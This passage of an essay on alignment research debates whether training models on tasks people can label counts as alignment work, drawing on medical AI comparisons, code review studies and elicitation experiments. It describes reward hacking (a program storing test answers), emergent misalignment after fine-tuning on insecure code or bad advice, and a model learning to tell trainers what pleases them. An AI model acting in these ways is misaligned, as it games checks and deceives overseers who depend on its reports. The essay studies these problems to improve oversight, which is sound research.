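A harder version followed in April 2026, with about a third of its conversations taken from doctors' attempts to expose models' weaknesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives scores of 43.7 for physicians, 48.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 43.8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for xAI's Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when set up for clinical work in a product that can search the medical literature. The physicians were a strong reference group, since TechTarget quotes OpenAI as saying that they worked on tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and access to the web. But OpenAI wrote the test, and its own models scored highest.

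OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports a comparison that didn't use written criteria. Physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated them against models' replies. Across 3,500 reviewed replies, the panel rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians'. The panel also found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed information less often than the physicians did. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

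Together, these comparisons are good evidence that the best models now write better replies to typed medical questions than individual doctors do, including specialists. They can't show that a model has passed the evaluation threshold, because each relies on physicians' evaluations, through either written criteria or a panel's ratings. When a panel prefers a model's reply, its members have recognised that the reply is better. If physicians generally held a false belief about a drug, a reply that corrected it could lose marks.

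A high average can also hide failures that any doctor would catch. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that models' HealthBench scores fell by a third in the worst case, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. A model might therefore know more than its overseers about drug interactions but be worse than they are at noticing that a patient needs an ambulance. Applying the criterion would require counting these as different tasks.

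Evidence about the evaluation threshold requires a standard that doesn't depend on the overseers' opinions. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, a Google study, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in 60 invented cases, so the true diagnosis was known. An AI system called g-AMIE interviewed each actor by text, then drafted a note with possible diagnoses and a plan. An experienced primary care physician reviewed and edited the note without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. Other physicians, who could see the true diagnosis, rated the note before and after the edits.

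The reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases (7%) and reduced it in 13 (22%). Edits improved human clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 20% of cases when the notes came from doctors with only a few years' experience and 17% when they came from nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Some of this difference has an innocent explanation. In an automatic check, g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, against 53% for the less experienced doctors, and a reviewer can't improve a diagnosis that is already correct. Many edits also shortened g-AMIE's wordy notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, and the raters may have marked the shortened notes down. Vedadi and colleagues add that the unfamiliar format probably made clinicians look less able than they are. But a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain why 13 notes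 got worse. In at least some of those cases, an experienced physician seems to have replaced a better diagnosis with a worse one, as we would expect if the model had passed the point where people can evaluate it unaided.

On average, assistance helps overseers keep up. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions correctly 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time with advice from a language model. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. Physicians who had been wrong also accepted correct advice more often when it came with a citation, 77% of the time compared with 34%. Advice with a citation may differ from other advice in other ways, so the citation may not account for the whole difference.

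These figures matter more when several overseers use the same assistant. If three physicians received the same wrong advice and decided independently, a majority would resist it 98% of the time at the higher rate but only 28% of the time at the lower one. At the lower rate, the group would usually repeat the assistant's mistake. An assistant can therefore make each overseer more accurate while also causing mistakes that are harder to remove by asking more overseers.

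### Programmers who run out of time

A programmer may miss a mistake in a model's code because she wouldn't understand it, or because she never gets time to look. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where the second problem became common. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

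The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the reviews changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

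The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This fits people with limited attention and a growing workload, and doesn't suggest that the code had become too advanced for them. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

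He and colleagues found that, among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written with AI drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to completion. Reviewers may have found them harder to judge, or may have had more to say. The study didn't test whether reviewers would have judged the code correctly with as much time as they wanted. The reviewers were also deciding what to put into a product, not training a model, although a company could use such approvals as a training signal.

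Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting bugs in a sample of code changes, giving some reviewers ten minutes per change and others a full day, and comparing which bugs each group misses. Bugs that only the hurried reviewers miss reflect a lack of time. These errors can still be systematic in the narrow sense, because every hurried reviewer might overlook the same subtle bug, and ten of them would then do no better than one. The criterion should therefore count an error as systematic only if reviewers would still make it with more time and more people.

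The distinction matters for training because a developer doesn't have to label everything a model produces. The company could have senior engineers spend a week reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen code changes, then train the model on their judgments. That would help if its reviewers were just overworked, but not if they would still approve flawed code after studying it for a week.

An assistant that points out bugs could make up for a lack of either time or knowledge. Leike described an experiment at OpenAI in which people judged whether solutions to programming tasks were correct without being able to run them. The researchers knew which solutions passed their tests, so they could check the verdicts. People helped by a model trained to find flaws did somewhat better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

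Sampling becomes less useful as each piece of work takes longer to check, which is one reason Cotra is interested in scalability. If an expert needed a year to review a single change to a program, a few hundred careful labels would take a few hundred years of expert work. Even if the overseers could judge every line, supervising the model would still be an unsolved problem.

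## Is training on answers people can label only capability training?

Charlie Steiner broadly supported Cotra's proposal but worried, in a comment under her essay, that her main example was too easy. Someone who wants expert medical advice from GPT-3 can fine-tune it on a corpus of expert medical advice. For the pregnant patient, the corpus would contain doctors' replies recommending nitrofurantoin, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning would be enough. Nobody would have to work out how people who know little medicine could supervise a model that knows more.

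He also suggested a slightly more sophisticated version, in which the model learns to predict a reply together with a score for how good it is. Suppose doctors give a reply recommending cranberry juice 2 out of 10, one recommending ciprofloxacin 4, and one recommending nitrofurantoin 9. A model that imitated all the replies would produce all three. A model that had also seen the scores would learn $\pi(y \mid x, s)$, the probability of reply $y$ given question $x$ and score $s$, and its developers could then ask only for replies that score 9. Steiner hoped they could also ask for a score slightly above any in the data. That would work if the model had learned what makes advice better, but it might just produce a longer and more confident reply.

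Cotra answered that supervised learning wouldn't be enough for a team that followed her standard of choosing a fuzzy task at which the model can do better than people. She argued that OpenAI's Reddit model had improved on the posters' summaries because it learned from feedback instead of only imitating those summaries. She expected developers to need further methods if a model could also surpass people's evaluations, such as breaking questions into parts or training models to explain their decisions. Steiner thought supervised learning could have broadly reproduced the Reddit result. The comparison with carefully written summaries that Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford might have helped to settle the disagreement.

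Neither of them was defending the criterion. Steiner called supervised methods important, but feared their success would draw people away from approaches based on understanding models. He didn't expect those methods to be enough for far more capable systems, which might learn by acting in the world and face situations unlike anything in their training. But his example is a good test of the labelling argument for the criterion. On this argument, people can label the answers to some tasks correctly, and training on correct labels produces the behaviour they intended, so no problem specific to alignment remains.

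### How long experts can go on labelling

Steiner placed medical advice in a "supervisable regime", where a model has reached its potential once it gives people the knowledge experts already have. That description was reasonable in 2021 but fits less well now that some models outperform the experts who would write the training corpus.

Fortune (2026) describes a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center that compared emergency room diagnoses from o1-preview, an OpenAI model released in 2024, with those of two attending physicians in internal medicine. Two other attending physicians assessed the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model, and their assessments favoured the model. Training it to imitate the first two physicians would therefore probably have made its diagnoses worse. But doctors could still recognise the better answers, as in OpenAI's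 comparisons.

The result also covers only part of medicine. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the press release's claim about "emergency room decisions" because the model had produced second-opinion lists of possible diagnoses and had not made decisions in real time or managed patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, includes a similar warning in a supplementary table of recent trials. Leading models can match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but most of the studies use simulated or neatly structured cases and don't establish that the models are safe or effective in real care. Doctors may therefore still be the best people to show a model how to look after a patient who is getting worse,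 even if they are no longer the best at listing possible diagnoses.

### Answer keys with mistakes in them

An exam with an answer key seems to avoid these difficulties. But keys contain mistakes, and the mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose the key to a medical exam is wrong on 3% of questions, and that the model's errors are independent of the key's. Leaving aside the few questions on which both are wrong, the disagreements between them divide as follows:

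| Questions the model gets wrong | Questions on which model and key disagree | Share of disagreements where the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 7% |
| 10% | 12% | 22% |
| 2% | 5% | 60% |

When the weakest model disagrees with the key, an engineer who always sides with the key will nearly always be right. When the strongest model disagrees, she will be wrong more often than not, and training against the key on those questions will penalise more correct answers than incorrect ones. To do better, she needs someone who can judge the disputed questions on their merits. As the models get stronger, the same exam gradually changes from a task people can label into one where they have to work out whether the model's answer is better than the key's.

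Programming tests have a related weakness. Imagine a set of tests that rejects 5% of correct programs and accepts 5% of faulty ones. If a model writes correct programs 80% of the time, only about 1% of the programs that pass are faulty. If it succeeds 20% of the time, the figure is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%.$$

Imperfect tests therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, where a model has the most to learn. Developers can correct for the errors, as Cai and colleagues do, but they first need a rough estimate of the error rates, which usually requires competent people to inspect a sample.

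Medical benchmarks have already caused a dispute of this type. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a paper in *Nature Medicine* that compared general-purpose models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 with specialist tools such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert. The general-purpose models did better on several popular benchmarks. The company behind OpenEvidence replied that the benchmarks weren't reliable enough. Its first complaint was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions. The company had an obvious interest in discrediting a comparison it had lost, but contamination would be a real problem even if every answer in the key were right, because a model can remember that the answer is E without knowing which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy.

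For some questions, no answer key would satisfy everyone. Steiner contrasted medical advice with moral advice, where he expected experts to disagree, for instance on how much of one's income to give to charity. Cotra doubted that morality was the dividing line. She cared about whether the people evaluating an answer could tell what was going on. But moral disagreement is a problem for the labelling argument even when everyone understands the question. Asking a thousand people instead of ten gives a better estimate of how opinion divides. Developers would still have to decide which opinion the model should express, if any.

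### Right answers that fit more than one behaviour

Now suppose that every label is right and nobody disputes any of them. Training adjusts a model according to its answers to the training questions, so it can't separate two models that differ only elsewhere. In symbols,

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) = \pi_2(y \mid x) \text{ for every training question } x \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(\pi_1) = \mathcal{L}(\pi_2).$$

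If every pregnant patient in the clinic's five thousand examples happens to mention her pregnancy in her opening sentence, a model that learns to check only that sentence will fit the doctors' replies as well as one that learns to check the whole message. But it will be dangerous for a patient who describes her symptoms at length and adds at the end that she is 22 weeks pregnant. The doctors could have labelled her case too if they had thought to include it.

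Researchers disagree about how often models learn the wrong pattern. In a draft of her essay, Cotra wrote that some conceptual research assumes that whenever several patterns fit the data, a model will never learn the one that seems natural to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented that this aptly described the whole history of machine learning, unless one only asks for correct answers to new examples of the same type. Cotra replied that many researchers point to cases where neural networks generalise much as people do. She hadn't found those arguments very compelling, but she was uncertain. InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French shows that Yudkowsky's description is too sweeping. It doesn't show that developers can rely on models to learn the intended pattern, and checking the labels again wouldn't tell them whether a model had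 done so.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it favours any behaviour that earns the reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Say a model has to write a program that calculates a child's dose of a drug from the child's weight, and the tests use weights of 10, 20 and 30 kilograms. A program that stores only the three correct doses passes every test but fails for a child who weighs 15 kilograms.

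Suppose the model's honest attempts pass the tests 40% of the time, and one attempt in a thousand stores the answers instead. Many training algorithms compare each attempt's reward with the average, which here is about 0.4. A program with stored answers always earns 1, which is 0.6 above average, while honest attempts overall earn about the average. Training therefore makes storing the answers more common, even though the tests contain no mistakes. Microsoft's medical model did something milder when it learned to give its answer before its reasoning.

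A programmer would easily recognise the stored answers, so under the criterion, training the model to stop storing them would count only as capability training. That seems wrong if the model could have written the general formula. Christiano defines alignment in terms of what a model is trying to do, and that would be the problem here, insofar as one can attribute aims to the model.

Developers can use hidden tests with different weights, or give feedback on how the model reached its answer. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued for the second approach in a comment on Cotra's draft. If the people or programs giving feedback can see how a model reasons, they can select for models that get the right answer for the right reason. But judging the reasoning may be much harder than checking the answer. A patient with an answer key can confirm that the model was right to choose nitrofurantoin,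 but she may not be able to tell whether it correctly explained why the alternatives are unsafe. So even a task with easily checked answers can raise the problem of supervising a model that knows more than its overseers.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. The models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The models could still refuse directly harmful requests, so researchers distinguish it from a jailbreak, in which someone gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

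Later experiments replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. The effect appeared in three families of models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. It also appeared when researchers trained only a very small addition to a model, called a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and left the original parameters alone. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input $h$ by a large matrix $W$, and a rank-1 adapter changes the result to

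$$Wh + b\,(a^{\top}h),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two lists of numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Whatever the input, the adapter can only push the layer's output along the single direction $b$, by an amount that depends on $a^{\top}h$. Such a small change has little room for a long list of separate bad habits, one for medicine and another for politics. More likely, it strengthens some general tendency that the model already had.

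A defender of the labelling argument can fairly reply that it is about training on good answers, and the answers in these experiments were bad. The experiments don't show that training on correct medical advice makes a model misaligned, but they do show that training on a narrow, easily judged task can affect much more than performance on that task. A security engineer could have identified the flaws in the code, and a doctor the errors in the medical advice, but neither could have predicted the answers about power from the examples.

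The experiments themselves are also a problem for the criterion. People knew exactly what was wrong with the training answers, so the criterion wouldn't count these fine-tuning projects as alignment work. But researchers learned something from them about how training changes a model's general behavior, which matters for any system trained in a similar way, including systems far more capable than people. A funder who applied the criterion would have rejected useful safety research.

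The experiments also matter for tasks with automatic checks. Tests often show whether a program works but not whether it is secure. A model that writes working but insecure code then gets full reward, so its developers end up training it on examples much like those in the experiments. Whether the broad effects follow may depend on how often this happens and on what else the model learns at the same time. A developer who measures only how many tests the model passes won't find out whether those effects have occurred.

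In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that the effect is broad but stronger on some evaluation questions than on others. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task to see whether a model could learn the task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. Because they tested only one task, they can't rule out that some other schedule would work, but adjusting the schedule doesn't look like an easy remedy.

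Two of their other findings suggest that the result depends on the model as well as on the labels. The model's internal activity on an evaluation question before the narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The fine-tuning also shifted internal activity in fairly similar ways for training and evaluation questions, as one would expect if a common change underlay both. Two developers who train different base models on identical labels could therefore get quite different behavior outside the task.

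Researchers are also looking for ways to prevent the broad effects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions work by Soligo and colleagues on fine-tuning that avoids them using a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the same measure of drift used in RLHF. Other researchers compare a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning and find readable traces of the training in the differences. Methods like these could be useful even if the overseers knew the answer to every training question.

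### Failures too rare to find by sampling

In a later online discussion of RLHF, Christiano gave two reasons why models trained with it may still be misaligned. People make mistakes when they evaluate answers, and some decisions have such high stakes that good performance on average isn't enough. Perfect labels would solve the first problem, but developers would still have to prevent rare disasters.

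In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to build a system that could continue a story without describing an injury to anyone. Almost any reader can say whether a character gets hurt, so labelling a passage takes no special expertise. The team used people's labels to train a program, called a classifier, to judge whether a passage contained an injury, and discarded the continuations it flagged. People then looked for injuries the classifier missed, and the team trained it on those passages too. This made further failures harder to find, but Redwood did not get the failure rate as low as it had hoped.

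Simple arithmetic shows why labelling a random sample won't do the job. Suppose the system fails on a fraction $p$ of stories. The probability that $n$ randomly chosen stories contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, a team needs a sample with no failures that is large enough to make this probability 0.05 or less, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

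To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, people would have to read about three million stories without finding an injury. At a minute each, that takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one reader. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take 25,000 years. The result would apply only to stories like those in the sample. Someone who deliberately wrote strange openings might provoke injuries far more often.

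Having people search for failures is more efficient than reading at random, but it leaves the team unsure whether a failure is absent or just hard to find. This is a problem of supervision even though every reader is better than the model at recognising an injury. The criterion would therefore exclude Redwood's project. It would do so even more firmly if it counted only mistakes that extra time and people couldn't correct, because an unlimited supply of readers could in principle check everything. But no team has unlimited readers, and a powerful system might need to fail only once to do irreparable harm. I think this is the clearest counterexample to the idea that good labels leave nothing for alignment researchers to do.

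Cotra welcomed work on reliability but ranked it somewhat below her own proposal. She argued that most attempts to make models more reliable don't deal with tasks that are harder for people to supervise, and she expected the problems most like the long-run one to appear when researchers push for excellent or superhuman performance. She also thought reliability was less neglected, because it already had a larger academic field than alignment and because companies have to make their products reliable, whereas they can choose products for which expert labels exist. The topic also attracts people with many other concerns, such as fairness and autonomous weapons, so she thought it would be harder to tell who was working to reduce long-term risk.

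Her points about neglect and motivation are reasons to fund other work, and they would weaken if academics stopped working on reliability. They are irrelevant to whether Redwood was doing alignment work. Her point about supervision is relevant, but today's projects can resemble the later problem in more than one way. Health advice resembles it because the overseers know too little, while Redwood's stories resemble it because even one failure is unacceptable and the overseers can't check everything in advance.

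### Go and machine-checked proofs

In formal mathematics, as in Go, a program can supply the training signal however far the model surpasses its overseers. A mathematician writes a theorem in a language such as Lean, a model proposes a proof, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The program can check even a proof thousands of lines long that no mathematician could have found or would have the patience to read.

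In these cases, the criterion and the labelling argument that is supposed to support it lead to different conclusions. Such training can count as alignment work under the criterion, because the model outperforms its overseers, but it shouldn't count under the labelling argument, because correct labels are available for every game and every proof. The labelling argument depends on whether developers have a good training signal, and outperforming the model at the task is only one way to get one.

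People who use proof checkers still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A mathematician who forgets this may get a valid proof of a theorem she didn't intend. Reading a statement is usually much easier than reading its proof, so proof checkers still make supervision much easier. They help less in medicine, where nobody knows how to write "good advice for this patient" as a formal statement.

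Yudkowsky wrote in a comment on Cotra's discussion of AlphaGo Zero that a training signal nobody can corrupt solves some alignment problems but leaves others, especially inner alignment, the problem of making sure that the aims a system acquires in training match the training signal. A system that aims to win at Go and a system with a different aim that winning serves for now could play identical games and receive identical rewards.

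He thought the danger depended on how much ability the task could require. Unlimited training on noughts and crosses would be harmless, since a program soon reaches perfect play. Real-world problems have no such limit, so he expected unlimited training on one to keep making the system more capable until its aims became lethal. He thought unlimited training on Go might produce either a system that just played extremely well or one with dangerous aims of its own, depending on the training method.

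This argument is about what could happen, and Yudkowsky gave no example of a Go program with hidden aims. The experiments on emergent misalignment make it somewhat more plausible that training on one task can change how a model behaves on other tasks. But those experiments used language models that had already learned about power and harm from large amounts of text, while AlphaGo Zero had learned only Go. A language model trained to prove theorems is more like the models in those experiments, so its developers have more reason to examine how it behaves outside mathematics.

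Yet Yudkowsky didn't think that training on such tasks was useful alignment research. He wrote that a team that picks a new mechanical task with a clear training signal and no people involved won't have to confront any interesting part of the problem, because researchers already know how to train networks on such signals. An alignment problem can therefore remain in a system even though the people who trained it did nothing to solve it. The labelling argument conflates whether a problem remains with whether the training helped solve it. The argument is often right that routine training on good labels teaches researchers little about alignment, but wrong that there is nothing left to learn.

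Cotra excluded AlphaGo Zero's training from her proposal, but she suggested that researchers could try to build tools that reveal enough about the program's internal workings to teach professional players something new about Go. If the tools worked, experts might later use similar ones to judge whether a model that picks stocks better than any person was really trying to pick the best ones.

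## Drawing out what a model knows versus teaching it something new

In comments under Cotra's essay, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, criticized the phrase "narrowly superhuman". He wrote that AlphaGo Zero fits the description but has no hidden knowledge to draw out, since its knowledge is limited to Go. By contrast, if GPT-3 had more knowledge of illness than the average person, it probably had more knowledge of chemistry, mechanics and politics too, but little of this appeared in its answers.

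He then asked why it mattered whether the model was superhuman. Perhaps the important thing was to get answers out of a model without first putting them in, for instance by fine-tuning it on carefully selected medical advice. Choosing a model that knows more than its overseers would then be a precaution against their supplying the answers. If none of the overseers knows which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy, a model that learns to recommend nitrofurantoin can't have got the answer from them. On this view, people who apply the criterion confuse a feature of a good experiment with what the experiment is about.

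Cotra replied that the superhuman part was central, because her proposal was practice for supervising systems more capable than almost everyone. She also doubted that hidden information covered every project she had in mind. The idea suited advice, but seemed awkward for a model's unused ability to write stories or solve programming puzzles. Demski preferred her later wording about poor performance that is mostly due to misalignment. That wording is close to his position because it implies that the model has an ability it isn't using.

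### Two pictures of GPT-3

Demski described two pictures of GPT-3 and guessed that the truth lay somewhere between them. In the first, the model represents what is true about an illness and then adds the mistakes that a particular sort of writer would make. One way to write this is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,P(y \mid t(x), s),$$

where $t(x)$ is the model's estimate of the truth about question $x$, and $s$ is a type of writer, such as a doctor or an anonymous forum user. When the pregnant patient's question looks like a forum post, $P(s \mid x)$ favours forum users, and the reply recommends cranberry juice. Fine-tuning only has to move the weight towards doctors. The same move improves answers about malaria and migraine, so a few examples on one topic should help with the others, including questions that the people who wrote the examples couldn't answer.

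In the second picture, GPT-3 has absorbed many true and false statements about illness, and nothing in the model distinguishes the true ones from the false. Training it on examples about urinary infections would then teach it only about urinary infections. Getting good advice about malaria would require someone who knows about malaria, and Cotra's project would be "basically doomed".

Another commenter thought that a model with no general sense of truth might still learn something medically valuable. For example, the severity of a drug's side effects might depend on 15 facts about the patient, combined in a way that doctors had never noticed but that GPT-3 could learn from Reddit posts. Demski thought this was possible. He considered it alignment work to get a model to tell people something it knows but isn't trying to tell them. Recovering the pattern from the statistics of the model's text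 didn't seem to him related to alignment, though it might teach researchers something useful about drugs.

He also sketched a way to draw out knowledge that amounted to RLHF, with people judging whether GPT-3's replies were smart and helpful. He fully expected this to bring out some of what GPT-3 knew. InstructGPT's success fits that expectation, but people's judgements also contain information, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from knowledge already in GPT-3 and how much came from the labelers.

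### Knowledge that nobody can check

Even if the first picture is right, fine-tuning may not get the truth out. Christiano had earlier written about "inaccessible information". He imagined a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. To predict well, it may need a detailed representation of her thoughts, but people can check only its predictions, not its claims about what she is thinking. He defined information as accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that supplies checkable information would supply it as well, and as inaccessible otherwise. For example, whether you are coughing is accessible, but what is happening in your immune system may not be.

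Suppose developers train the model to answer both sorts of question, rewarding correct answers where they can check and plausible, consistent answers where they can't. Christiano saw at least two policies it might learn. It might translate its internal representation of Alice into words and report what she is thinking, or it might give whichever answer will most please the people training it. The second policy may be simpler, because it doesn't have to translate thoughts into words, and a model that understands its training well enough will score at least as well with it. The two policies give the same answers to questions that people can check.

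He called the argument informal and mentioned some possible ways around it. For example, a model that works out the truth and then decides what to say does more computation than one that just reports it, though he didn't know how to exploit the difference.

This kind of information exists only where overseers can't check the answer, so anyone trying to draw it out is supervising a model that knows something they can't verify. Demski's distinction and the criterion therefore give the same result in these cases.

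### Looking inside the model

Yudkowsky took the idea of hidden knowledge more literally in his comments on Cotra's draft. He wrote that GPT-3 has a lot of medical knowledge, but that nobody knows where it is or how to make the model apply it in place of its other habits. He was more hopeful about finding this knowledge and causing the model to use it than about treating the model as a black box and pushing it towards healthcare from outside. If people still understood so little about a system with superhuman abilities, he expected everyone to die. He gave OpenAI's Reddit experiment some credit for finding a more efficient way to push, although it didn't involve looking inside the model.

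Cotra was interested in Yudkowsky's approach but worried that tools resembling neuroscience wouldn't work on a model whose concepts people don't share. She edited her draft to put less emphasis on human feedback. Under Yudkowsky's approach, it matters less whether the model outperforms its overseer. Researchers could develop such tools on a model that knows less medicine than they do, and this might even be easier because they could tell whether the tools had found the right facts.

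Yudkowsky thought sandwiching was a different and in some ways much more ambitious project. GPT-3's medical knowledge was already implicit in its training text, so the task was to steer the model towards it. In sandwiching, non-experts supply the training signal, and researchers want results better than that signal. He saw this as partly a capability problem, since a system that can outdo its training data is better at learning, whatever it is used for. In his view, researchers would be asking for a more capable method and hoping it also turned out to be easier to align. But he saw an important related alignment problem. People can be fooled, so someone who uses a system to search for good answers needs a way to stop it from finding answers that merely fool them.

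Whether a sandwiching experiment is a capability problem depends on what the model already knows at the start. If it knows the relevant medicine, poor labels only have to draw out that knowledge. If it doesn't, the same labels have to teach it something that the people providing them don't know.

### Easy questions and hard ones

To tell elicitation from teaching, researchers need some sign that the model had the knowledge before training. One sign is that the training contained too little information to teach it. Another is that training improves answers to questions quite unlike those it used, as Demski's first picture predicts.

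Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found both. They gave Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, easy questions with correct answers and then tested it on hard ones. In one comparison, the easy questions were high school science and the hard ones college science. Some runs put ten solved examples or fewer in the prompt, and others trained on 160. The researchers measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

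$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

The gap is the difference between a model's score on the hard questions with hard examples and its score with none. If the model scores 40% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 56% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 16 of the 20 points, or 80% of the gap.

The share of the gap recovered was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the examples were much easier than the test. On college science questions, prompts with 8th-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and prompts with 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%.

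Ten answers to four-option questions carry at most 20 bits of information, about as much as a six-digit number, so Llama must have learned its college science elsewhere. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. To test whether the examples merely show the model what format to answer in, they also used trivially simple questions in the same format. The difficulty of the examples still mattered, so format wasn't the whole explanation.

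The percentages are less impressive than they look, though, because there were just as few hard examples, and ten college questions can't teach college science either. A figure near 100% means that two small sets of training examples worked about equally well. It doesn't show how much better a model would do after extensive training on expert labels. The researchers also couldn't rule out that Llama's training data had included the test questions. And people had already worked out the answers to all of the hard questions, since otherwise nobody could have marked them.

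The experiment still poses a problem for the labelling argument behind the criterion. A high school teacher could label every easy question correctly, so by that argument, training on her labels would be only capability training. Yet those labels might let her get a model to answer questions that are too hard for her. They may even be the better choice when experts are available. In one test, training on easy examples with 10% of their labels wrong produced better results on college questions than training on hard examples with 20% wrong.

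### Labels without people

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without human labels altogether. (Weak-to-strong experiments, which come later, keep the labels but take them from a weaker model.) Their method is called internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It starts with a base model and a pile of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and searches for the set of "true" and "false" labels that fit together best. The score for a set of labels $D$ is

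$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label $y_i$ from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. Without $I(D)$, a set that labels every claim "true" can score well.

The search typically begins with eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable, fixes any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. At the end, the researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

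Labels can be consistent with each other and still be false. The researchers give the example of judging whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Someone could choose honesty and correct code, or lying and cheating, without contradiction. The search selects honesty and correct code because of the concept of "harmless" that the model has already learned.

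The results below are for Llama models:

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | answer key | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | answer key | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | bloggers' own reports | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | one person per pair | 65.5% | 68.0% |

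The blog posts are the clearest case of a model outperforming people. Answers were scored against the gender the bloggers had reported, so the results don't depend on what the annotators believed. Five annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, and they did little better than chance on the pairs they labelled for training. Training on good human labels would have required better-informed people, but ICM reached nearly 80% without any human labels.

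On helpfulness, by contrast, the ICM-trained model's advantage may come only from averaging out individual annotators' quirks. This is possible because each human training label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four people.

Wen and colleagues tested whether Llama would have done as well with any labels of similar accuracy. The ICM labels worked better than a set with the same number of errors placed at random. They suspect that the ICM labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely, as one would expect if training was drawing out knowledge the model already had.

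They then used a version of the method at Anthropic, where several of them worked, to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet's base model. The base model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so this is weaker evidence than the blog result.

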